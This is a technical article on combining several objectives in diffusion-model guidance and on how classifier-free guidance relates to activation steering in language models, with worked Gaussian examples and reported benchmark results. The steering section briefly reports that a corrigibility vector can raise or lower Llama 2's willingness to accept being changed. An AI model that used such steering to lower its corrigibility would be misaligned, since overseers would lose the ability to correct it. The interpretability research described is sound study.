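Better samplers can bring the output closer to a product of densities, but some requests have no good answer for them to find. Suppose one wish corresponds to N(−3, 1) and another to N(3, 1). Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the two centres, the logarithm of their product is

−(x + 3)²/2 − (x − 3)²/2 = −x² − 9

Normalised, this is N(0, 0.5). At the centre of this distribution, each objective's density is only e^(−4.5), or about 1%, of its peak. The samples satisfy neither objective, yet they cluster more tightly than samples drawn for either objective alone.

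### A compromise without a warning

The term −9 measures the conflict. The overlap integral, ∫p₁(x)p₂(x)dx, is e^(−9) times its value for two identical objectives, or about 1/8,100 of it. A user could tell from this number that the objectives hardly overlap, but ordinary guidance never computes it because guidance uses only scores, which leave out constants.

At noise variance v, the two scores add up to

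−(x + 3)/(1 + v) − (x − 3)/(1 + v) = −2x/(1 + v)

Two copies of N(0, 1) give the same sum, so a sampler that receives only this sum can't distinguish severe conflict from perfect agreement at any noise level. The spread of the samples doesn't reveal the conflict either, because the product has a variance of 0.5 however far apart the centres are.

The separate scores still show the conflict. At x = 0 and v = 0 they are −3 and +3, which cancel when added. The Feynman–Kac weights of Skreta and colleagues also accumulate the effect of the conflict during sampling. Over the whole run, it lowers every sample's log weight by 9 compared with two copies of N(0, 1). This has no effect on resampling, which depends only on the samples' weights relative to one another. A developer who also recorded the average weight could use it to estimate how much the two distributions overlap.

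### What weights can express

The usual response to a conflict is to give the wishes different weights. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two log-densities, the result is a Gaussian with centre 3(w₂ − w₁)/(w₁ + w₂) and variance 1/(w₁ + w₂):

| Weights | Centre | Density at the centre under wish 1, relative to its peak | The same under wish 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | −1.5 | 32% | 0.004% |
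| 1.8 and 0.2 | −2.4 | 84% | 0.00005% |

Changing the ratio of the weights moves the compromise towards one objective or the other. Doubling both weights halves the variance of the distribution but leaves its centre unchanged, so stronger guidance only makes the samples cluster more tightly around the same compromise.

Weights cannot give one objective strict priority over another. Suppose the first objective is meant to keep x below −2, and the second is only a preference. Weights of 5/3 and 1/3 put the centre at −2, so half of the samples still exceed the limit. If the preference then moves from 3 to 9, the same weights put the centre at −1, and 92% of the samples exceed the same limit.

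*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning people's preferences into optimisation problems, formally defines the two kinds of request. A lexicographic objective minimises violations tier by tier, so an improvement in a lower tier can't make up for a loss in a higher one. Weighted penalties allow a large enough improvement to make up for such a loss.

### Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance

Conflicting pushes can do harm even when a good answer exists. Yu and colleagues study flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that carry noise to data along a deterministic path, and steer them with several rewards at once. The usual shortcut adds the gradients of all the rewards, each computed at the predicted clean sample. Their bound on the resulting error, measured as a squared distance between the intended distribution and the actual one, has three terms:

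- Coupling shift: the rewards change which starting noise should lead to which finished sample, but the shortcut keeps the original pairing.
- Gradient misalignment: this term is proportional to G(G − 1)μ²(1 − cos φ), averaged over the path, where G is the number of rewards, μ is the length of each gradient and cos φ is the average cosine of the angles between them.
- Local approximation: one predicted sample stands in for all the possible ones. This term grows with G, with the curvature of the rewards and with the uncertainty about the finished sample.

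The factor G(G − 1) is 2 for two rewards and 12 for four. The factor 1 − cos φ is 0 for parallel gradients, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones.

The second term can greatly overstate the error. Yu and colleagues derive it by assuming that the correct push is as strong as it would be if all the gradients pointed the same way. For example, two rewards that concern independent features have perpendicular gradients. Adding their exact steering terms then introduces no error, but the second term is still well above zero.

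They call this harm an energy trap. Two rewards might each have two peaks, one of which they share. The shared peak is the best answer, but the sum of the rewards can have another, lower peak between the two unshared ones. The gradients cancel there, and a sampler that comes near may stop. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, the pushes cancel at the best available point.

Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance first computes a conflict score:

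conflict score = 1 − average cosine between pairs of gradients

It converts the score to a weight w between 0 and 1 and applies

guidance = (1 − w) · summed gradients + w · learned correction

Yu and colleagues run the guided sampler to the end from many noisy points and record the total reward it reaches. They train a small network to predict that reward from the noisy point, and use the gradient of its prediction as the correction. They train the network only where the conflict score exceeds a threshold, because the summed gradients work well elsewhere.

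The conflict score can be high even when the objectives are compatible, because it compares only the directions of the scores. For N(−0.1, 1) and N(0.1, 1), the scores at x = 0 are −0.1 and +0.1, so the conflict score is 2, its maximum. But the overlap integral is 99% of what it would be if the two distributions were identical.

### Tests on clusters and faces

The first test used three Gaussian clusters in two dimensions and two classifiers as rewards. For a pair of labels whose gradients conflicted strongly, summing the gradients put 72% of samples within two standard deviations of a correct cluster's centre, while the new method put 94% there. A perfect sampler would score about 86%, the share of a two-dimensional Gaussian that lies within that distance. The new method therefore avoids the shortfall, but it probably packs its samples too tightly. Yu and colleagues left out the one pair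 of labels that no data satisfied, so this test does not show what the method does when the labels can't both be satisfied.

They then edited photographs of faces from CelebA-HQ using pairs of prompts: sad and angry, sad and happy, or sad and curly hair. Identity similarity, which measures how much the face still looks like the same person, rose from 0.543 with summed gradients to 0.681. The average score for how well the image matched the text, computed with a separate model, rose from 0.525 to 0.597, while a measure of overall change to the picture got slightly worse.

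Another baseline was PCGrad, a method from multi-task training that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. Its results were uneven, with match scores of 0.650 for the first prompt and 0.337 for the second. Yu and colleagues argue that such projection suits training better than sampling, because training can make up for a weakened step later, whereas a sampler moves on to the next noise level. *Integration Matters* (2026) nevertheless builds on PCGrad, combining the gradients of several constraints into one direction and using a learned network to set the step size.

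### Guiding a robot

Robot controllers can also be generative models, with a sequence of positions or movements in place of an image. Guidance can then add requirements that were absent from training. Yu and colleagues tested this in simulation on two tasks. In the first, a model trained on collision-free paths steered a point through a maze while meeting two new requirements. In the second, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another while avoiding two obstacles, in one version with an added reward for smooth movement. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task:

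| Method | Maze, fixed obstacles | Maze, extra goals | Maze, moving obstacles | Maze, one of each obstacle | Stacking, obstacles | Stacking, obstacles and smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gradients | 16 | 23 | 42 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| PCGrad | 27 | 32 | 46 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GLASS-FKS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 24 |
| Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance | 79 | 72 | 61 | 36 | 72 | 61 |

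GLASS-FKS is a resampling method based on the same idea as the Feynman–Kac correctors. It always completed the maze but took about three times as long per path. Its paths broke 0.3 to 0.6 of the new requirements on average, compared with 0 to 0.8 for Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance. It did much worse at stacking, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the high variance of its samples in a task that demands precision.

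In the hardest stacking test, the learned correction raised success from 9% to 61% and cut violations from 1.8 to 0.4 per run. It required about 20 minutes of training beforehand and added roughly 10% to the time per sample. Without obstacles or guidance, the same controller succeeded every time, so the correction recovered a little over half of the success rate lost by summing the gradients.

A corrected path can also complete the task but hit a wall on the way. With moving obstacles, 51% of the corrected paths hit a maze wall, which the original model had learned to avoid. The best maze results came from adding the correction to a conventional planner, which refines a path by trying many random variations. This combination completed the task in 95% of runs on average, and 98% of its paths avoided the walls.

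### Blending fine-tuned models

When nobody knows in advance which compromise a user will want, developers can prepare for a range of them. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune one copy of an image generator for each reward r, aiming for a density proportional to p(x)e^(r(x)/α), where α sets how closely the copy stays to the original. During generation, the user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1, and the sampler applies

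blended prediction = w · (model for reward 1) + (1 − w) · (model for reward 2)

The first half of the shortcut for reward gradients replaces log E[e^(r/α)] with E[r/α], which justifies combining the separate steering terms. An average is linear in the reward, so the steering term for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their steering terms. Cheng and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail when α is very small.

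They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward for matching the prompt and VILA, a model that rates aesthetics. After fine-tuning on 25 prompts about coloured objects, they used 1,000 new prompts for evaluation. With equal weights, the results were:

| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.18 | 5.5 |
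| One model fine-tuned for equal weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 11.1 |
| Diffusion Blend, one model chosen at random per step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 5.6 |
| Averaged network parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 5.5 |
| Reward gradients | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 121.6 |
| CoDe, selection among 20 candidates | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 185.3 |

Blending performed as well as a model trained specifically for equal weights. Choosing one model at random at each step, with probabilities given by the user's weights, was almost as good and required running only one model per step. This works because the random choices average out over many small steps.

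The advantage persisted when the rewards conflicted. A reward for small JPEG files favours smooth pictures with little detail, which VILA scores low. A model tuned only for file size scored 1.52 on that reward and −0.40 on VILA. An equal blend scored 1.00 and 0.18, while averaging the parameters gave 0.30 and 0.02.

A second version blends a fine-tuned model with the original one:

(1 − λ) · original + λ · fine-tuned

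This is the formula for classifier-free guidance, with λ in place of γ and the original model as the reference. λ can be set above 1, which sometimes corrected the colours of objects that fine-tuning had left wrong.

Diffusion Blend makes a compromise between objectives easier to adjust, but it doesn't remove the conflict between them. An equal blend of models for N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) would still put the samples around 0.

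### One model with a slider

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the user's reward weights as an additional input. The goal is to cover the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no reward can rise without another falling.

For each training prompt, the method draws random weights for the rewards, generates a group of images and scores every image on every reward. It then standardises each reward separately within the group, computes a training loss for each reward, and combines the losses using the weights. Without the separate standardisation, a reward that ranges from 0 to 100 would dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1, whatever weights the user chose.

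Golan and colleagues tested photorealism against a sketched look in Stable Diffusion 3.5. With an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, they tested following an instruction against preserving the original picture. They compared methods by hypervolume, the area of the score chart containing every point that some setting of the method matches or beats on both rewards. Each test used 100 prompts.

For photorealism and sketching, ParetoSlider reached a hypervolume of 0.870. Rewriting the prompt with a language model reached 0.827, and five models trained with different fixed weights together reached 0.435. For editing, ParetoSlider reached 0.574, the five fixed models 0.516, and varying the strength of ordinary text guidance 0.561. ParetoSlider's lead over the two methods that need no training is small. It also had five settings, against three rewritten prompts and four guidance strengths, and adding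 a setting can never lower the hypervolume. Its clearer advantage is smooth control, since all five of its settings were on its own Pareto front.

A weighted sum of rewards can also miss acceptable compromises. Suppose three possible images score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With any weights that add up to 1, the third image's weighted score is 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so training for the highest weighted score never favours the third. Golan and colleagues tried combining the losses with a different rule, smooth Tchebycheff, but found a similar front and less gradual transitions.

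Diffusion Blend needs one fine-tuned model per reward but can add a reward without retraining the existing models. ParetoSlider takes the same compute to run as its base model but needs new training to add a reward. Both depend on the quality of the reward models. Golan and colleagues give the example of a sketch reward that responds to greyscale pictures, which would distort every trade-off involving it.

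### Choices when wishes conflict

Guidance directly provides only one response to a conflict, which is to reweight the objectives. Reweighting suits objectives that have a meaningful middle ground, such as a picture between a photograph and a sketch. It also requires someone to decide how much of one objective to give up for the other.

Ranking objectives requires an order of priority and a procedure that respects it. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) adds two such procedures to a robot controller without retraining it. The first limits each lower-priority push so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't worsen a higher-priority objective. For example, if the main push is (2, 0) and the secondary one is (−3, 1), their sum moves backwards along the first axis. Removing the opposing part of the secondary push makes the sum (2, 1). The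 second procedure generates several candidates and filters them by each objective in order of priority. On a navigation benchmark, the method followed the ranking substantially better than tuned weighted sums. In a manipulation task where a fixed weight could match the desired order, both approaches had similar best results, but the ranked method worked over a wider range of settings.

Filtering works only if the sampler produces suitable candidates. In the Gaussian example with a limit at −2, only 0.2% of samples from the equally weighted product meet the limit. Sampling from the first objective alone raises this to 84%, and the user can then choose the sample closest to 3 from those that meet the limit.

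A hard constraint requires a test for acceptable outputs and a sampler that enforces that test. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) notes that reward-based guidance generally doesn't guarantee that samples meet a constraint. One alternative, projection, replaces each step's prediction with the nearest one that meets the constraint. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that projection eliminated violations in several settings with discrete data.

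*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) instead uses a form of classifier guidance, with a network that predicts whether a noisy sample will end up acceptable. For two constraints, it adds the gradients, which relies on the same independence assumption as Composable Diffusion. Conflicting constraints violate this assumption. For example, if the data lie at −1 and +1 and the noisy value is 0, the constraints "end at +1" and "end at −1" each have a 50% probability of being met. Treating them as independent gives a 25% probability of meeting both, but no sample can do so.

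*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) distinguishes a limit on an average from a limit on every sample. A rule that at most 5% of images may show a logo limits the average, while a robot that must never hit a person needs a limit on every path. Primal-dual methods can enforce limits on averages by raising a constraint's weight while the average violates it and lowering the weight afterwards.

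Sampling alternatives means giving the user some results for each objective instead of a blend. It makes sense when satisfying either objective alone would be acceptable. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths may run straight into it. Guidance can supply the alternatives if the user runs it separately for each objective, but someone still has to choose between them.

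A system can refuse only if it can recognise that no acceptable answer exists, for example because an overlap falls below a chosen threshold or a search fails to find a sample that meets every constraint. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that AI systems first discard actions that violate constraints such as privacy or consent, then optimise softer preferences among the rest. It treats the case where no action remains as a separate problem. This case does not arise in ordinary guidance, because the sampler returns an image or a path for any set of weights.

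## Guidance and activation steering in language models: the shared formula

Without special training, a language model can make both of the predictions that classifier-free guidance needs, because it can continue a text with or without the prompt before it. Activation steering follows the same formula under simple assumptions, even though it works by adding a stored vector in the middle of the network.

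### Guidance on next-token probabilities

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied guidance to ordinary language models. For each possible next token w, they compute

log p̂(w) = log p(w) + γ[log p(w|c) − log p(w)] + constant

Both probabilities also depend on the text written so far. The prompt c is in place for p(w|c) and removed for p(w). Taking exponentials gives

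p̂(w) ∝ p(w|c)^γ p(w)^(1−γ)

This is the tilted distribution for a single token. Unlike a diffusion sampler, a language model draws from it exactly, because it can list every possible next token and normalise over the list. Here is an example with three tokens and γ = 2:

| Token | With the prompt | Without the prompt | Before normalising | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60²/0.30 = 1.200 | 0.79 |
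| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30²/0.30 = 0.300 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10²/0.40 = 0.025 | 0.02 |

The prompt does not affect B, but guidance still lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.20, because A's probability rises and the probabilities must sum to 1.

Lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a language model less random, raises p(w|c) to a power and does not use the reference. In this example it would have nearly the same effect as guidance, because the reference is almost flat. Unlike temperature, though, guidance can change the ranking of the tokens. If the probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with the prompt and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) without it, guidance at γ = 2 gives (0.33, 0.63, 0.04), which makes the second token more likely than the first.

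Guidance can also promote a token that is unlikely both with and without the prompt. For example, a fourth token in the table with a probability of 0.001 with the prompt and 0.000001 without it would have a weight of 0.001²/0.000001 = 1 at γ = 2, which gives it a guided probability of about 40%. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a plausibility threshold, which excludes tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability under the ordinary prompt. The threshold departs from the probabilistic formula but works well in practice.

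### From one token to a whole text

Sanchez and colleagues derive the token rule from a target for whole texts, p(text) · p(c|text)^γ. For texts of more than one token, however, the rule generally misses this target, because it normalises at each position separately. The normalising constant is

Z = Σ p(w|c)^γ p(w)^(1−γ)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Z depends on the text so far, so it does not cancel when one compares two texts.

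Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is A or B with 50% probability each, with or without the prompt. After A, the prompt doesn't affect the second token. After B, it raises the probability of X from 50% to 90% and lowers that of Y from 50% to 10%. At γ = 2, the normalizing constant Z for the second token is 1 after A and 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 after B. Under the tilted distribution over whole texts, B therefore comes first in 1.64/2.64 = 62% of cases. Under token-level guidance, B comes first in only 50% of cases, because the first token's probabilities don't account for the prompt's effect on the second token.

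For γ above 1, then, token-level guidance gives too little weight to texts along which the two predictions disagreed strongly. Jiang and Ma's formula for image samplers contains the same kind of penalty. When the two predictions are close, log Z is approximately

½γ(γ − 1) · Σ p(w)[p(w|c)/p(w) − 1]²

which has the same factor ½γ(γ − 1) as their penalty, with a squared relative difference in probabilities in place of the squared difference in scores. The remedy is also the same in principle. One could write many texts in parallel, multiply each text's weight by Z at every token, and resample.

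### Gains and losses in the 2023 experiments

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance at γ = 1.5 on standard benchmarks. For LLaMA-7B, a small model of that time, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6% | 81.3% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 66.3% | 75.4% |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 52.5% | 58.9% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 73.0% | 76.9% |
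| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56.0% | 52.7% |

The LAMBADA result beat the 77.9% scored by PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Guidance helped most where the answer had to follow closely from a passage or question. But the losses on TriviaQA and BoolQ do not fit any simple rule, and Sanchez and colleagues could not explain the exceptions they noticed.

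Guidance runs the model twice per token, which nearly doubles the computation, so "Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance" also compared guided models with unguided ones of twice the size. Of nine tasks, five showed no significant difference, two favored the guided models, and two favored the larger ones. The lack of a significant difference on five tasks doesn't establish that the two perform equally well on them.

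A test on short Python programs showed the trade-off between fidelity and diversity. With one attempt per problem, a small code model solved 11.0% without guidance (γ = 1), 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once fell from 22.0% to 20.1% and then 17.6%. With guidance, the model never solved some difficult problems that it had occasionally solved without it. In a separate analysis of 32,902 prompts, guidance reduced the mean entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7.

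For chat assistants, "Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance" used the default system prompt as the reference and an edited version as the condition. For example, the default prompt asked for "an appropriate response" and the edited one asked for a sad response. The contrast between the two prompts then reflects only the edit, much as it does with a negative prompt in an image generator. In a blind test with 611 votes from 71 people, 75% favored the guided answer at γ = 3 for following the system prompt. Relevance to the user's question did not decline until γ reached 4.

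Despite these results, developers have not widely adopted guidance for running large language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026). That paper uses the contrast during reinforcement learning instead.

### Later work on logits

Image generators that write one token at a time depend on guidance much more than text models do. To find out why, Zhou, Pan and colleagues studied three such generators in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026). When they always chose the most likely token under the ordinary conditional prediction, the images were nearly a single colour. When they chose tokens by the difference between the conditional and unconditional logits alone, the images were overloaded with texture.

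The predictions with and without the prompt mostly share their top candidates, which tend to repeat the preceding tokens. Suppose repeating has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.9 without it, while a more distinctive token has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Guidance at γ = 2 then reduces the probability of repeating from 0.6 to 0.2.

Zhou and colleagues proved that this tendency can arise in a well-trained model, specifically a small transformer with one attention layer, because training images contain many patches of nearly uniform colour. Guidance here therefore differs from autoguidance, where it makes up for a failure of training. The result also suggests why success with image tokens need not carry over to text, which is not mostly one word repeated. Because the two predictions overlap, reusing part of the conditional computation for the unconditional one saved about 25% of the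 attention computation with little loss of quality.

Other methods change logits without a second prediction. *SDA*, for example, redistributes the output probabilities according to a user's instructions, without fine-tuning. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second prediction with token counts. Its method, SWAI, compares how often each token occurs in texts with the wanted property and in other texts, and stores a log-odds score for each token, adjusted for the uncertainty of rare tokens. At each step, SWAI takes the model's most likely candidates, picks those with the highest stored scores, and adds a constant δ to their logits. Accuracy on reading level was highest at δ = 1.5, which multiplies the probability of a picked token relative to an unpicked one by about 4.5.

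With Llama 3.1 8B, a language model classified 84.5% of SWAI's texts as having the requested reading level, compared with 37.1% for prompting and 39.0% and 35.1% for two earlier logit methods, GeDi and DExperts. For politeness, SWAI reached 77.2% and DExperts 68.8%, but SWAI's texts were less predictable to a language model, which can indicate less fluent writing. Prompting was a weak baseline because An and colleagues used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The results still show that a fixed table can steer style, even though its only information about the sentence in progress is the list of candidates.

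### Guidance in diffusion language models

Some language models generate text by diffusion, so image guidance applies to them directly. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one to paraphrase questions. The model represents each token as a vector, refines all the vectors in a sentence together, and then replaces each with the nearest vector that belongs to a real token. During training, Buzzard blanked 10% of the inputs so that the model would also learn to make unconditional predictions.

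As γ increased above 1, quality, measured by overlap with human paraphrases, rose and then fell, while different runs produced more similar sentences. Guidance also caused a problem late in text generation that does not occur with images. Once the conditional and unconditional predictions are both close to the same token's vector, the difference between them is mostly error, and extrapolating along it moves the prediction away from any real token.

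Buzzard therefore reduced γ in proportion to the remaining time. This schedule ends at γ = 0, the unconditional prediction, which does little harm if the conditional prediction is nearly the same by then. Quality peaked at a starting γ of 4.0, compared with 2.5 for constant guidance, and the peak was higher. However, the schedule was not better at every level of diversity.

*Projected Autoregression* (2026), which also predicts continuous vectors but commits to tokens in order, got its best results with γ between 1.5 and 3. Above that range, the tokens it drafted ahead became more coherent but less varied.

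### Contrastive activation addition

Guidance needs a condition that someone can write as a prompt, and a second run of the model for every token. Activation steering moves most of this work to a preparation stage. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced what is now a standard recipe:

1. Collect hundreds of multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One asks whether the model consents to being changed.
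2. Run the model on each question twice, once ending in the letter of the wanted answer and once in the letter of the unwanted one.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
4. Subtract the unwanted activation from the wanted one in each pair, and average the differences.

The result is the steering vector

v = average of [h(question, wanted letter) − h(question, unwanted letter)]

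During generation, contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds αv to the residual stream at the same layer, at every position after the user's prompt. A negative α pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

Pairing removes what the two runs have in common, such as the topic of the question, but not the difference between the letters A and B. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter. If the wanted answer were always A, this difference would end up in the vector too. Averaging over many pairs makes the vector less noisy than in Activation Addition, an earlier method that used a single pair of prompts.

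The steering layer was chosen by testing every layer. Layer 13 had the largest effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 usually did in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector with a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector had almost no effect on the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which was 0.60 with the vector and 0.63 without it.

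Other methods take the direction from a classifier's weights or from the main axis of variation in the activations. In a controlled comparison, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the mean difference did better than both on most tasks.

### The steering vector as a gradient

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, connect this recipe to probability densities. Let p₊ be the density of activations on the wanted examples and p₋ the density on the unwanted ones. Suppose that both are Gaussians with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the identity matrix as covariance, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. The gradient of the log-density ratio at an activation h is then

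∇ log [p₊(h)/p₋(h)] = −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

The terms with h cancel, leaving the mean difference that CAA uses. Guidance in a diffusion model adds the gradient of log [p(x|c)/p(x)], which has the same form. The earlier example of N(2, 1) and N(0, 1) is the one-dimensional case, where the score difference is the same at every x.

Under these assumptions, the steering strength α also corresponds exactly to the guidance strength γ. Adding αv to activations drawn from p₋ moves their mean to μ₋ + α(μ₊ − μ₋) and leaves the covariance unchanged. The tilted density p₊^γ p₋^(1−γ) is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance when γ = α. If unwanted activations come from N(0, 1) and wanted ones from N(2, 1), steering with α = 3 and guidance with γ = 3 both produce N(6, 1).

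This holds only for activations that start in the unwanted state. If a prompt already puts the model in the wanted state, its activations start at N(2, 1), and adding v once moves them to N(4, 1), which corresponds to γ = 2. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, because a fixed vector is not adjusted for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can produce different results in different contexts.

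Real activations may not have an identity covariance. If the wanted and unwanted examples share a different covariance Σ, the gradient is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which gives less weight to directions with a large variance. For a mean difference of (2, 2) and variances of 1 and 4, the gradient is (2, 0.5), whereas the mean difference weights both directions equally. If the covariances differ, no constant vector equals the gradient. For the earlier pair N(0, 1) and N(0, 2), the mean difference is zero, so CAA would have no effect, while guidance pulls every sample towards the centre.

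### Probes and multi-step steering

A linear probe is a classifier that computes θ · h, a weighted sum of the activations, and converts it into the probability that h belongs to the wanted examples. The probe's log-odds estimate the log-density ratio up to a constant, and their gradient is θ, again the same at every h. When Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) uses the probe's weights as its direction, it therefore follows the gradient of an estimated log-density ratio, without assuming that the activations are Gaussian.

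Zhao and colleagues also interpret the addition itself. Consider an activation that moves continuously according to

dh/dt = ∇ log [p₊(h)/p₋(h)]

Adding a multiple of the gradient once follows this equation in a single large step, called an Euler step. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) presents this as a common framework for such methods. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, point out that the single step is exact for CAA under the Gaussian assumption, because the direction never changes. They say that the correspondence for existing methods covers only the direction of the push, since each method sets the size in its own way.

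More steps can help only if the direction depends on the activation. Zhao and colleagues' method, ODESteer, trains a classifier on both the activation's entries and their products, so its gradient depends on the activation. ODESteer moves the activation a short distance using this gradient, then computes the gradient again. In control theory, this is feedback, whereas adding a fixed vector is open-loop control because the vector doesn't change with the activation.

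They compared three versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives a combined score for truthful and informative answers, in per cent:

| Model | Linear probe (ITI) | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain comes from letting the direction depend on the activation, and only one or two points come from taking several steps.

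ODESteer rescales every gradient to length 1, which makes the steps stable but discards the gradient's original length. So its steps stay the same length even when the activation already looks like the wanted examples, unlike the guidance term in a diffusion model.

Dalili and colleagues also apply the log-density-ratio reading to methods that rotate activations instead of adding to them. Activation lengths at a given layer vary little between inputs, by 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean in the four models they measured. A large added vector can change the length by much more, so these methods keep the length fixed and change only the direction. Their method, COBRAS, matches wanted activations with unwanted ones and derives a direction from the matches. When the matching no longer favours any particular pairs, the direction reduces to the gradient of an estimated log-density ratio.

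### The steering vector as a reweighting of tokens

The density-ratio argument describes only the effect of steering on activations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect on words in a simplified language model. The model stores one vector h for each context in its training data and multiplies that vector by a matrix W to obtain the logits. It has no other layers and has learned the next-token frequencies in its training data perfectly.

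Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the logits change by αWv. Since v is the mean stored vector of the wanted contexts minus that of the unwanted ones, Wv is the difference between their mean logits. After the softmax,

p_α(w|context) ∝ p(w|context) · e^(αM(w))

where M(w) is the average of log p(w) over the wanted contexts minus its average over the unwanted ones. Token-level guidance can be written in the same way:

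p̂(w) ∝ p(w|c) · e^((γ−1)[log p(w|c) − log p(w)])

The number α corresponds to γ − 1, and M(w) to the bracketed term. The two formulas would be identical if the only wanted context were the current text with the prompt and the only unwanted context were the current text without it.

The three-token example shows what happens when they are not. Suppose the steering vector comes from contexts with the probabilities in the table at the start, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the wanted context and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for the unwanted one. Then e^(M(w)) is (2, 1, 0.25). In a new context where the model gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), steering at α = 1 changes the probabilities to (0.53, 0.27, 0.20). If the prompt doesn't affect the next-token probabilities in that context, guidance keeps them at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for any γ.

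In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that each concept consists of its own separate set of tokens and that each context contains only one concept. The model also lacks a real transformer's later layers and normalisation. Their experiments suggest that the formula comes closest to holding at the final layer. When they steered strongly there, the tokens that came to dominate were those with extreme values of M, as the formula predicts. This was generally not so at intermediate layers, where people usually steer.

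They also proved a result for real transformers that has no counterpart in guidance. As α grows, normalisation makes the steering vector outweigh everything else, and the next-token probabilities approach a limit that does not depend on the prompt. As γ grows, token-level guidance comes to favour the token with the largest ratio p(w|c)/p(w), which still depends on the prompt and the text generated so far.

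### Where the two methods differ

| Method | What it contrasts | When it computes the contrast | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level guidance | Predictions with and without the prompt | At every token | Next-token probabilities |
| SWAI | Word counts in two collections of text | Once, in advance | Logits of likely candidates |
| CAA | Mean activations on wanted and unwanted examples | Once, in advance | Residual stream at one layer |
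| ODESteer | Activations on wanted and unwanted examples, through a classifier | Classifier in advance, direction at every step | Residual stream at one layer |

Guidance compares two predictions for the text or image being generated, so its push adapts to that text or image. A fixed steering vector averages the contrast over past examples. If those examples were multiple-choice questions and the model is now writing a story, the vector is still the average difference between answers to the questions. ODESteer's direction depends on the current activation, but its classifier is fitted only to past examples. A fixed vector takes much less computation than guidance, because it needs one vector addition per position instead of a second run of the model for every token.

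The guided score in a diffusion model includes the model's own score, which pulls the sample towards plausible data, as well as the contrast. Steering adds only the contrast. In the Gaussian example, the log-density ratio keeps rising as h moves along v, so following its gradient has no natural stopping point. The later layers process the shifted activation, but they were not trained to return it to the normal range.

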